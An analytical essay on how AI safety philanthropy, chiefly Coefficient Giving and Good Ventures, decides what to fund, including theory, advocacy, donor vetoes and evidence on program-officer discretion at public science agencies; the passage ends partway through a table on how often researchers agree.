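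Theoretical alignment research is a useful comparison because it got neither a large call for proposals of its own nor much company money. Mathematical theorists try to prove general facts about how AI systems learn and behave. Conceptual researchers reason about what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet and what a solution would have to achieve.

Some of these researchers believe that Coefficient Giving neglects them because few of its officers can tell good theory from bad. According to one critic, the organisation seems to hope that AI systems of about human ability will help solve alignment for much more powerful ones. The critic argues that people can safely use such help only if they know precisely what question to ask and how to recognise a right answer, and that working this out takes theory. In the critic's view, the organisation instead funds experiments by academics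 because experiments give quick feedback and are fairly easy to judge, and the resulting methods may work on today's models but fail on a system far more intelligent than its makers.

The critic thought this could make the whole technical programme harmful. Other donors might assume that such a large funder had the subject covered. The critic also said that researchers who would prefer to do theory were taking empirical jobs because those were the jobs that existed, and had recently met two who had more or less burned out from doing so. Finally, the critic argued that better-behaved models would speed up AI development before anybody knew how to make later models safe.

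That last step is the weakest because it assumes that current safety methods speed up AI a lot and do very little to make powerful systems safe, and the critic offered no measurement of either effect. The point about jobs is easier to believe, though two people are very few.

The funder's stated reasons partly match the critics' view. In the 2025 call, staff wrote that they were far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on superhuman systems, and that fixing this seemed to require fundamental research. The original version of the call, which Coefficient Giving published under its old name, also includes the main argument against relying on theory, which is that fundamental research in a young field often takes years or even decades to produce anything usable. Staff thought there might still be enough time, but the organisation's leaders now believe that transformative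 AI could arrive within a few years. If it does, an experiment that improves the monitoring of next year's models has a clear advantage over theoretical work.

The other reason to prefer empirical work is that an experiment can fail visibly, so an officer who misjudged it finds out. A conceptual argument can look impressive for years and still be wrong, and officers without the background to judge it have little to go on except the author's reputation.

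Suppose that one conceptual proposal in 20 is excellent and that each costs $200,000. A funder whose staff can't tell the proposals apart would spend an average of $4 million for each excellent project. A funder with an expert who recognises the excellent proposal and can discard three-quarters of the weak ones would spend about $1.15 million. The first funder could reasonably give conceptual research a low priority, and the second a high one.

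The marks in the 2025 call fit this explanation fairly well. Coefficient Giving set a high bar for conceptual research on AI risks and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the subjects the critics care about most. Staff were more favourable to mathematical theory. They invited work on why models generalise as they do, and they starred research on estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to find by testing. Mendel had worked mostly on mathematical theory before he became a grantmaker. The 2025 grant list also includes a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require.

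So the complaint is more convincing about conceptual research than about mathematics. Theory as a whole is also an imperfect comparison for interpretability, since Mendel worked on both. Conceptual research is a better comparison, because no officer is known to have specialised in it, and it is the part of theory that staff discouraged most.

Even in conceptual research, the lack of grants is only one possible cause of slow growth. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's interpretability team and no government institute ready to use its results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation devoted to fundamental alignment research, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Open Philanthropy didn't start conceptual research and did little to speed it up. Whether its reluctance slowed the field depends on how many capable people would have done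 this work if someone had paid them.

One critic suggested that the disagreement persists because most theorists who talk to Coefficient Giving are asking for money, which gives staff grounds to discount what they say, and because many of them are bad at describing the case for empirical work in terms its supporters would accept. The critic proposed giving experienced theorists a budget to pass on to others, since many of them wouldn't leave research to become grantmakers. Coefficient Giving would then need to judge a handful of people instead of every proposal, although good theorists might be as hard to identify as good theory.

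Funding has since begun to arrive, with 2026 grants for Tsimerman's institute and for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution's work as "rigorous alignment research", which could include work that isn't theoretical. Tsimerman's institute could become the clearest case of a funder starting new work, because few top mathematicians have worked on AI safety before. Recording now how many are already considering the field would help measure the institute's effect, since AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

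## Governance research, advocacy and the subjects Good Ventures stopped funding

Advocates of AI regulation have a complaint much like the theorists'. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, Jason Green-Lowe argued that the main AI safety funders pay for too much research and too little advocacy, partly because most of their grantmakers come from research. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws, including a licensing system. Most of the large funders had turned CAIP down. Green-Lowe opened the series by asking for donations, without which CAIP would have to close within 30 days, and it has since closed.

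So he had an obvious interest in finding the funders at fault. But he also explained how he counted, which lets readers see how much the result depends on his choices.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe looked up people who work on AI governance in the United States, using their organisations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles. He sorted them mainly by job title, counting policy analysts as researchers and communications directors as advocates, for example. He divided the time of managers and support staff between the two groups. He arrived at the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

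Green-Lowe left out CAIP's own ten employees because he expected them to need jobs in other fields soon. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1 researchers per advocate. Job titles are also a rough guide, since a think-tank researcher may spend a lot of time briefing officials. He allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. That gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost three to one.

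*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* later applied Green-Lowe's ratio to US AI safety as a whole, although Green-Lowe had excluded technical researchers, who would have raised it.

He thinks the ratio is backwards because governance research mostly helps by making advocates more effective. A building site with 1,000 workers can use a full-time surveyor, but two people putting up a house should both be building. He also listed eleven policy ideas that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted as detailed legislation.

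This argument assumes that research has to go through lobbyists to change anything. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, speaking personally, however, credited most concrete progress, such as the government AI safety institutes and the export controls on chips, to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. Some of that work was presumably lobbying, so the examples don't show how the money should be divided. The staff member also thought that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, which is close to Green-Lowe's position.

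### The grantmakers' backgrounds

Green-Lowe then read the public biographies of people who seemed to evaluate AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). To count as a political expert, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to adopt a political position. He found one person who qualified, and counted five doubtful cases as half an expert each and ten people with about a year's experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of five experts.

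Another 15 people came mainly from what he calls academic-style research, meaning they had spent their working lives reading and writing long, abstract documents. He also counted each of the five doubtful cases, and three of the ten people with a little political experience, as half a researcher. This brought the total to 19 (15 + 2.5 + 1.5), or 3.8 researchers per political expert.

The numbers are so small that the five doubtful cases can change the ratio of researchers to political experts considerably. It would be 2.2 if all five were political experts and 8.6 if all five were researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way. But the census omits SFF's anonymous recommenders, and it counts someone at a small fund the same as an officer who moves far more money.

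By Green-Lowe's counts, funders employ about four researchers for every political expert and fund about three researchers for every advocate. He inferred from this that they fund the kind of work they are comfortable with. He suspected a bias in taste because he thought he had ruled out the objective reasons for preferring research.

Two similar ratios are weak evidence that one caused the other. The field began with research, so most of the people available to hire or fund were researchers. Changes in staff would provide a better test. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP. If background matters as much as Green-Lowe thinks, Open Philanthropy's grants for advocacy should have risen afterwards, compared with those of funders that made no such hire.

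Funders can also get expertise from outside their staff. One commenter replied that Open Philanthropy often consults people with policy experience and that hiring in a hurry is almost always a mistake. Green-Lowe addressed the use of consultants in his post. He believed that many of them were junior, some of them first-time congressional fellows, and that nothing obliged a grantmaker to record why she had overruled their advice. An officer who disagrees with her manager may suffer for it at work, but she faces no consequences for ignoring an outside consultant. He therefore wanted political experts on the staff, along with written scoring rubrics.

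### What tax law explains

American tax law gives funders a reason to prefer research over lobbying, whatever their personal tastes. Most research nonprofits are 501(c)(3) organisations. Their donors can deduct gifts, but the organisations can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as CAIP, can lobby without limit as long as its primary purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no deduction.

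A private foundation such as Good Ventures faces tighter rules. *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, from the US tax agency, the IRS, lists the kinds of spending on which a foundation owes a special tax. They include attempts to influence legislation or the outcome of a particular election, with exceptions for nonpartisan research and some other activities. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation can also support a charity that does a little lobbying, provided the foundation doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

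Grants to other kinds of organisation take more work. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* requires the foundation to make sure that the grantee spends the money only for the agreed purpose, to get full reports from the grantee and to report to the IRS. An officer who admires a think tank and a lobbying group equally will therefore find it much easier to give unrestricted money to the think tank.

But the law doesn't explain the whole gap. Open Philanthropy gave Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), $3 million in general support in August 2024, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026). *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports large Open Philanthropy grants to both the group's lobbying arm and its charitable arm. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund has employed a lobbying firm, according to the political data service Legis1. Rich donors can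 also give to lobbying groups personally if they forgo the tax deduction.

If tax law were the main obstacle, advocacy groups with charitable status should have had little trouble raising money. A reader of *Stop donating to AI safety research* named several such groups, including Palisade and PauseAI US, and said that all were short of money except perhaps the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The reader blamed the unpopularity of this kind of advocacy among big funders.

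The same post shows how easily a grant list can mislead. Its author searched for the word "policy" in a list of 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made from one fund in 2025, and found only three policy grants. A reader pointed out at least five more, all above $1 million, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and the research group GovAI. The author accepted the correction but noted that the recipients were all charities, so there was still a shortage of grants to lobbying groups.

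### Doubts about the advocates

Even a funder with plenty of political experience and no legal worries might have rejected CAIP. A former CAIP employee wrote an account of its closure after talking to people who knew the funders. The employee at first believed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but came to think that most would support it if it met a very high standard.

They worried mainly that a weak group would use up the little time lawmakers have for AI, and that clumsy advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. The employee doubted the first concern, because a politician who enjoys one event on AI may become more interested in the next, but found the second more persuasive. Congress seldom repeals a law outright. An officer who is cautious for this reason may understand politics well, and she is following Karnofsky's advice to consider a grant's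 worst plausible outcome.

CAIP also hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding team members early amid disagreements about its direction. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but the employee admitted that nobody really knew how much difference CAIP had made. The admissions about CAIP's mistakes and uncertain impact run against the employee's interest, so they deserve more weight than the rest of the case for CAIP.

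The employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, which the employee calculated was about $20 million a year. Anthropic alone has since given that much to start a bipartisan advocacy group. Officers at the large funders may therefore have less control over how much AI advocacy happens than Green-Lowe feared in 2025.

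Policy groups may also have reasons to limit how much they take from one donor. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out that a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and that a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget. A small grant to such a group may reflect the group's wishes, even if the officer would have given more.

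CAIP's case doesn't show how much the officers' taste mattered, because inexperience, tax law and reasonable doubts about CAIP would all have led to the same refusal. A clearer case would be a grant that an officer wants to make but a donor won't fund.

### Good Ventures withdraws

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, expand into new causes in the near term. The subjects it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation apologised for the harm to grantees and said that the decision didn't reflect the value of their work. It also said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

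Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised separately to the affected grantees for the surprise and for his organisation's part in failing to anticipate it. He said staff had wanted to explore, for example, whether digital minds, such as future AI systems, could have interests that matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work. Grant officers could no longer use Good Ventures' money to support it, however good their judgement of the subject.

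Neither organisation published a list of the subjects or grantees involved, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* (2024). Todd later drew up his own categories. They included many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high schools, and organisations of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that has been close to AI safety from the start. Among the rationalist organisations were MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Farmed invertebrates and wild animals were among the subjects outside AI.

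### The donor's reasons

Good Ventures' official explanation was that its leaders had taken on too much. Each new subject took up their time and energy, and they wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. Readers of Berger's announcement asked why research on digital minds should take more of a donor's time than technical AI safety, and Moskovitz answered many of them himself.

Moskovitz objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. He also cited limits on "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he called "more finite than capital". In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney through work unrelated to the grant. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for the district attorney, although he hadn't voted for him. He had once suggested endowing an independent fund so that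 somebody else would choose the grants, but his team told him critics would still hold him responsible.

His reasons differed by subject. He wasn't yet convinced that helping insects was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He did think digital minds deserved moral concern, but he was fully occupied with AI safety and wanted another funder to explain and defend the research. He thought the rationalists' habits of discussion made room for fringe opinions, and he didn't want to encourage that.

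Moskovitz had also lost some confidence in his advisers. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants, and his first impression of a grant did not reliably predict how he would feel about it later. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he wrote. The people-based approach that Karnofsky favoured depends on this trust, and a donor who loses it can withdraw an officer's discretion over a whole subject at once.

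Oliver Habryka, who works at Lightcone, put more weight on reputation. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his public image around 2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, staff could propose only projects that were obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was pretty one-sided, and Lightcone was among the groups that had lost support. Still, Habryka's and Moskovitz's accounts agree that officers lost some discretion for reasons other than the merits of the grants.

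A veto of this kind hardly shows up in payment records, because an officer has little reason to investigate a grant that she knows the donor will refuse. She may also avoid grants that he might refuse. After a critic described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect on them, but said he hadn't intended it.

The officers also lost more than the share of the budget suggests, because subjects that take less than 5% of the money can contain a larger share of the grants that staff think are best. The critic predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants and would call the change huge. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and called "huge" a matter of judgment.

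### Finding other donors

Officers still sometimes recommended these grants to other donors. The member of the AI governance team said that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy. The team had looked for such projects for years, with millions or perhaps tens of millions of dollars available from other donors, but had found only a few that met its standard. On this account, officers rejected more right-of-centre projects on their own judgment than because of the donor's veto.

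A critic replied that the team seldom met the people who could do this work, partly because of choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The founder of a conservative think tank may never apply if she has heard that the main donor dislikes such groups. The team would then see few good proposals and could honestly report a shortage.

Other donors filled some of the gaps Good Ventures left. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in its 2024 round but gave more than $19 million. Todd, one of its recommenders, described this as a response to those gaps. The money didn't cover all of them, and early in 2025 he reported that Lightcone faced a major shortfall. The reader who listed advocacy groups in 2026 counted Lightcone, with some hesitation, among those still short of money.

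The research group Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. A reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* reported that the Navigation Fund, another funder, had promised to keep the group's insect work going through 2026. Its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding at that point. The group had also probably lost significant funding for research on digital minds and had replaced only part of it, with no long-term commitments.

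Coefficient Giving estimates that the AI safety grants it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in the field. It wants to attract those donors, so it has a reason to make the grants sound good. But if the estimate is right, Good Ventures' limits make its AI safety funding less effective, because staff would have liked it to fund some of these grants.

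On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to funding digital minds research again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. The next day Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, published its appeal for more AI safety funders. The appeal gave some conservative policy groups as an example of grantees that might not suit Good Ventures. Berger didn't expect Good Ventures' change to make a huge difference, since by then his staff were taking more of their recommendations to other donors.

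## Studies of program officers at public research agencies

Coefficient Giving hasn't published the proposals its officers turned down, or what outside experts thought of the ones they funded. Some public agencies in the United States keep records of both, because outside reviewers score each proposal before staff decide. Researchers have used these records to compare officers' choices with reviewers' choices, and have reached conflicting conclusions.

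### Overruling the reviewers at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, hires scientists and engineers as program directors for three-year terms. Each director designs a program around a technical problem, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and invites proposals. Outside reviewers score the full proposals from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team and its management plan. The director reads the reviews and the applicants' replies and recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

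Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which 31% won funding. They called a winner "promoted" if it would have lost had its programme funded the same number of proposals strictly by average reviewer score. The battery programme, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner ranked below the reviewers' top nine was promoted. Of 165 finished projects, 55% had been promoted. If the programme directors had ignored the reviewers and picked at random, close to 69% would have been promoted, so the directors paid some attention to the scores, but not much.

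When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about. They liked proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another had given a low score. This resembles the champion rule in venture capital, except that the director decides which champion to believe. Leaving out proposals with fewer than three reviews weakens the finding that directors favored disagreement but strengthens the finding that they favored proposals with at least one high score.

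Directors also favoured proposals that a reviewer had called "creative" over others with the same average score. That finding could be luck, because Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, and there is about a one in seven chance that at least one of 15 irrelevant words would pass an equally strict test.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial interest, but the sample is too small to rule out large differences. The results are compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of their average, the promoted projects were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so a single critical reviewer may sometimes have been right.

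More seriously, nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have achieved. Also, even the oldest projects had only six years to produce results, and new energy technology can take decades to spread.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) also concluded that the directors' wide autonomy helped the agency succeed. Goldstein and Kearney's analysis began as consulting work for that assessment, so the two are not independent. Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

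Goldstein and Kearney couldn't measure how much directors' tastes differed, because each director made too few decisions. The 55% therefore measures how often directors as a group departed from the reviewers. A different director might have overruled the reviewers just as often and still funded many of the same projects. In interviews, some directors said they mixed safe and risky projects, while others wanted risky ones throughout. Several also wanted a range of technical approaches in each programme, and reviewers who saw only a few proposals couldn't judge that range.

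### Reaching and skipping at the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most government-supported medical research in the United States, offers fellowships to scientists who recently finished a doctorate. Outside reviewers score the applicants, but staff can fund someone with a worse score over someone with a better one. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, found that only about one applicant in ten was in a round where staff followed the scores exactly.

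Ginther and Heggeness tracked 14,276 people who had applied for fellowships between 1996 and 2008, recording the NIH grants they later won up to 2015. In each round, they ranked applicants by score and drew a line at the number of fellowships awarded. They then sorted applicants into four groups by which side of the line they fell on and whether they were funded. The table's last column shows how much more likely each group was to win an R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent researcher, than the unfunded applicants with worse scores.

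| Group | Score above the line | Got the fellowship | Extra chance of an R01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded in order | Yes | Yes | 8.6 points |
| Skipped | Yes | No | 8.3 points |
| Reached | No | Yes | 7.8 points |
| Not funded | No | No | Comparison group |

Program staff awarded some fellowships to applicants with worse peer-review scores than others they skipped. The applicants they chose were about 5 percentage points less likely to win a later research grant than similar applicants they skipped, despite having received a fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness concluded that peer review identifies future researchers better than staff discretion does.

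The size of the gap is uncertain. The direct comparison puts it at about 5 points, but the figures in the table differ by only half a point. The results can differ somewhat because each comparison matches a different set of applicants, but a discrepancy this large makes it hard to say how much harm the staff's choices did. Even equal results would reflect poorly on those choices, though, because the fellowship itself seems to help people stay in research.

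The measure of success also favours the reviewers. Peer review largely decides who gets an R01 grant, so the early reviewers were partly predicting what later reviewers would like. Staff may have chosen an applicant because she studied a disease their institute considered a priority. If she then joined a company and developed a treatment for that disease, she would count as a failure in these data.

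Fellowship decisions at the NIH also involve more people than grant decisions at ARPA-E. Program officers argue for their candidates in a meeting, staff agree on a list, and the institute's director or a delegate approves it. Ginther and Heggeness therefore tested the judgment of a group with its own priorities more than any one officer's taste.

### Small grants without outside review

From 1990 to 2006, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most subjects, let its program officers make small grants without consulting outside reviewers. A researcher usually discussed an idea with an officer, then wrote a proposal of a few pages. The scheme made 4,972 awards averaging about $54,000. Wagner and Alexander evaluated it in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013). They interviewed 20 NSF officers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied,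 and looked at citations.

One award paid for early work on reading DNA by passing it through tiny holes in a membrane, before any peer-reviewed paper had suggested the method. The project helped start an active field of research on rapid sequencing. Another award let a biologist test whether changes in gene activity were linked to changes in honeybees' behaviour.

Wagner and Alexander credited more than 10% of the awards with transformative results. They had expected spectacular results from about 1%, and a National Academies report had suggested about 3% for high-risk research. Their figure is hard to believe as stated, because they described this level of success as creating new fields, which would mean about 500 new fields in 16 years. The evaluation relied partly on grantees' and officers' reports about their own projects, and it had no comparison group. The Federation of American Scientists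 later wrote that researchers had found the scheme "wildly effective", a much stronger claim than this evidence supports.

The finding that officers rarely used their freedom is more reliable. They could have spent up to 5% of the NSF's budget at their own discretion, but a 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspected that the agency didn't reward staff for taking risks. They took the high success rate as evidence of caution, since riskier grants should fail more often. ARPA-E's directors leave after a few years and have less to gain from a record of safe choices. Letting officers overrule reviewers may therefore achieve little if their careers depend on avoiding embarrassment.

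Follow-up proposals give a better idea of what the small grants did. Two-thirds of the grantees who replied had used their results in an application for a regular grant or planned to. Of those known to have applied, 73% had already won a regular grant. Reviewers were evidently willing to fund many of these ideas once some results supported them. An officer's discretion may matter most for the first $50,000, before a researcher has results to show reviewers.

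Wagner and Alexander also found that the most fruitful projects tended to come from several conversations between a researcher and a knowledgeable officer. Some researchers hadn't realised how important their ideas might be. Mendel described similar conversations that led to Theorem, but in both cases the evidence comes mostly from people who took part.

### Why the findings conflict

Ginther and Heggeness have the strongest evidence on whether officers choose better than reviewers, because they could follow the people whom staff had skipped. Goldstein and Kearney could compare funded projects only with other funded projects, and Wagner and Alexander had no comparison group. If the NIH result applied everywhere, ARPA-E's directors might also have rejected better projects than the ones they promoted, but Goldstein and Kearney could not have detected this from their data.

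Discretion might work better at ARPA-E than at NIH. ARPA-E's directors were technical experts choosing projects for a problem they had defined themselves, so they probably knew things about the programme that reviewers didn't. NIH staff were choosing young scientists with short track records, and were less likely to know more than the reviewers did.

None of these studies can settle the argument for hits-based giving, which depends on rare successes. If 1% of energy projects were hits, Goldstein and Kearney's sample of 165 would contain fewer than two on average, far too few to compare promoted projects with the rest.

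Ginther and Heggeness proposed an experiment in which the NIH would randomly assign review panels to one of three systems. In the first, staff could overrule the scores freely. In the second, they could overrule them but would have to record their reasons. In the third, a lottery would choose among the applicants with the best scores. This would make it much easier to attribute differences in the results to staff discretion.

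### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

An officer can also steer research by persuading scientists to work on something new. The NIH tries to do this with requests for applications, which offer money for research on a particular disease, population or method. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change topic.

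Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. Suppose a cancer biologist sees two calls that offer the same money, one close to her current work and one further away. The difference in her chance of applying shows how reluctant she is to move. If she is more likely to apply when the distant call offers more, one can work out how much extra money would make up for the distance. Myers's model also accounted for bigger prizes attracting more rivals.

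A funding call's similarity to a scientist's past work affected her decision to apply far more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a call in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on her chance of applying as one at the 80th percentile.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the estimate from Myers's working paper. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year. That implies a starting point of around $330,000 a year. The abstract of the published version gives no figure. It says that the switching costs are large, but that targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

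Some of the NSF's $54,000 grants helped mid-career scientists enter new areas, which seems to contradict Myers's estimate. Those scientists probably already wanted to move and went looking for money, whereas Myers estimated what it would take to move people who were mostly content where they were. An officer who can find scientists who already want to move can therefore change the direction of research for much less money than his figure suggests.

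AI safety researchers may also change topics more easily than medical researchers. Many are students or recent graduates without a settled topic, and most don't have a specialised laboratory. Someone who studies interpretability can start writing evaluations with largely the same computers and programming skills. But AI companies can offer some of these researchers far more than a charity would, which makes them more expensive to attract. A standard deviation in Myers's data has no obvious equivalent in AI safety, so multiplying a typical grant by four would not give a very meaningful number.

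The general pattern probably does carry over. Researchers who answer a call are likely to have already been doing similar work. The professors who received two of Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants, for example, were already building AI agents. Such a grant may change what a team builds next without taking it far from its existing work. Drawing established mathematicians into AI safety, as Tsimerman's institute hopes to do, is likely to be harder.

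The terms of a grant can matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Both longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed. Although the grants were hypothetical, the answers suggest that a three-year grant alone may not make an independent AI safety researcher more willing to take risks if she has no job to return to when it ends.

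### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

The mathematician Warren Weaver is probably the best-known grantmaker who set out to change a science. He ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 to 1955. He thought biology would advance faster with the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he called this approach "molecular biology", a term hardly anyone used at the time. The foundation paid for expensive equipment, X-ray studies of large molecules and a major programme at the California Institute of Technology.

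The best evidence that Weaver redirected anyone is the career of the chemist Linus Pauling. Pauling had made his name studying crystal structures and chemical bonds. Weaver told him that the foundation was mainly interested in biology, and Pauling turned to haemoglobin and other proteins. He later helped discover the alpha helix, one of the basic shapes in proteins. By one count, 15 of the 18 people who won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965 for work related to the molecular biology of the gene had received Rockefeller money.

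Historians disagree about how much of this Weaver caused. Lily Kay argued that the foundation's money and priorities deeply shaped the field. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation mainly helped established scientists apply physical instruments to biology, and that it turned down a more original plan by a Cambridge group for an institute combining biology with mathematics and physics. Weaver's programme also concentrated on proteins, while genes turned out to be made of DNA.

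A funder who supports many of the best chemists will have many prizewinners even if all of them would have done the same work anyway, so the count of Nobel Prizes can't show how much Weaver influenced research. Pauling's change of subject is better evidence because Weaver asked for it and it happened soon afterwards. But physicists and chemists were becoming interested in living things for their own reasons in the 1930s, so Weaver may have sped up a change that had already begun, much as Open Philanthropy did with evaluations.

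### One director's programme in AI safety

Britain has given one person similar authority over a public programme in AI safety. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), like ARPA-E, follows the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under the mathematician and computer scientist David Dalrymple. That budget is meant to last several years, but it is not much more than each investigator on Coefficient Giving's technical team handled on average in 2025.

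Dalrymple argued that people should be able to use very capable AI in critical systems without having to trust it. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to balance an electricity grid. Experts would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as a blackout. The AI would have to supply a proof that, according to the model, its plan keeps the risk below an agreed limit. A simpler program would check the proof, and operators would use the plan only if the proof passed. As with Theorem's proofs, the guarantee would be only as good as the experts' model and statement.

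The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing such models, AI systems trained to use them, and trials in real industries. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single organisation for the AI systems, but in late 2025 it dropped that funding plan and shifted the programme towards the tools. By then commercial AI models had become much better at formal mathematics, which weakened the case for paying a new laboratory to train its own.

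ARIA checks its directors mostly before they spend money and when their terms end. A director publishes a thesis and invites criticism, and the agency's leaders must approve the programme. Directors serve limited terms, so a bad appointment needn't last. The National Audit Office audits the agency, but Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so a rejected applicant can't use that law to find out how a director reached a decision.

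### Applying this to a private funder

The studies make it plausible that Coefficient Giving's officers fund many projects that a panel would reject. ARPA-E's directors did so even though they had reviewers' scores. But the NIH results are a reason not to assume that an officer who disagrees with the experts must have seen something they missed.

ARPA-E's directors don't have to follow the reviewers, but the agency keeps their scores, so researchers can check years later who was right. Coefficient Giving could easily do something similar by asking two outside experts to score a sample of proposals, letting the officer decide as usual, and tracking both funded and rejected applicants. A small sample would add little work, and tracking the rejected applicants would avoid the largest gap in the ARPA-E data.

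A mistaken rejection usually does less damage in public science than in AI safety. A battery researcher whom ARPA-E turns down can try another government programme, a company or an investor. One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so a project it wrongly rejects is more likely to end. Fixed terms for grantmakers would also be harder to adopt in AI safety. ARPA-E can replace its directors every three years because many engineers could do the job, while Coefficient Giving says it struggles to fill its posts.

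Program officers at public agencies aren't necessarily better protected from interference from above than those at private funders. In August 2025 a presidential order told senior political appointees in US agencies to review grants using their own "independent judgment", as Ginexi describes in *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant*. NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’* reported that political reviews had held up hundreds of NIH awards. The studies of discretion at US agencies all used data from before the order. Private funders' officers aren't subject to such orders, but Good Ventures' withdrawal from whole subjects in 2024 limited officers' choices in much the same way.

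## Tests of how well grantmakers judge proposals

If Coefficient Giving asked two outside experts to score a sample of its proposals, it would soon learn how often they agreed, but it would take years to learn whether they were right. Experts who constantly disagree can't all be good judges, so low agreement is a warning sign. High agreement is harder to interpret, because experts may make the same mistakes.

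### How often AI safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers prefer the same proposals. Its main aim was to test whether AI models can judge safety research, but this required human judgments to compare the models with.

Researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written 93 proposals for a fellowship programme. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as why defences that score well in tests fail against new attacks. It then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 questions.

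Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, scored each from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Random guesses would match half the time.

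| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
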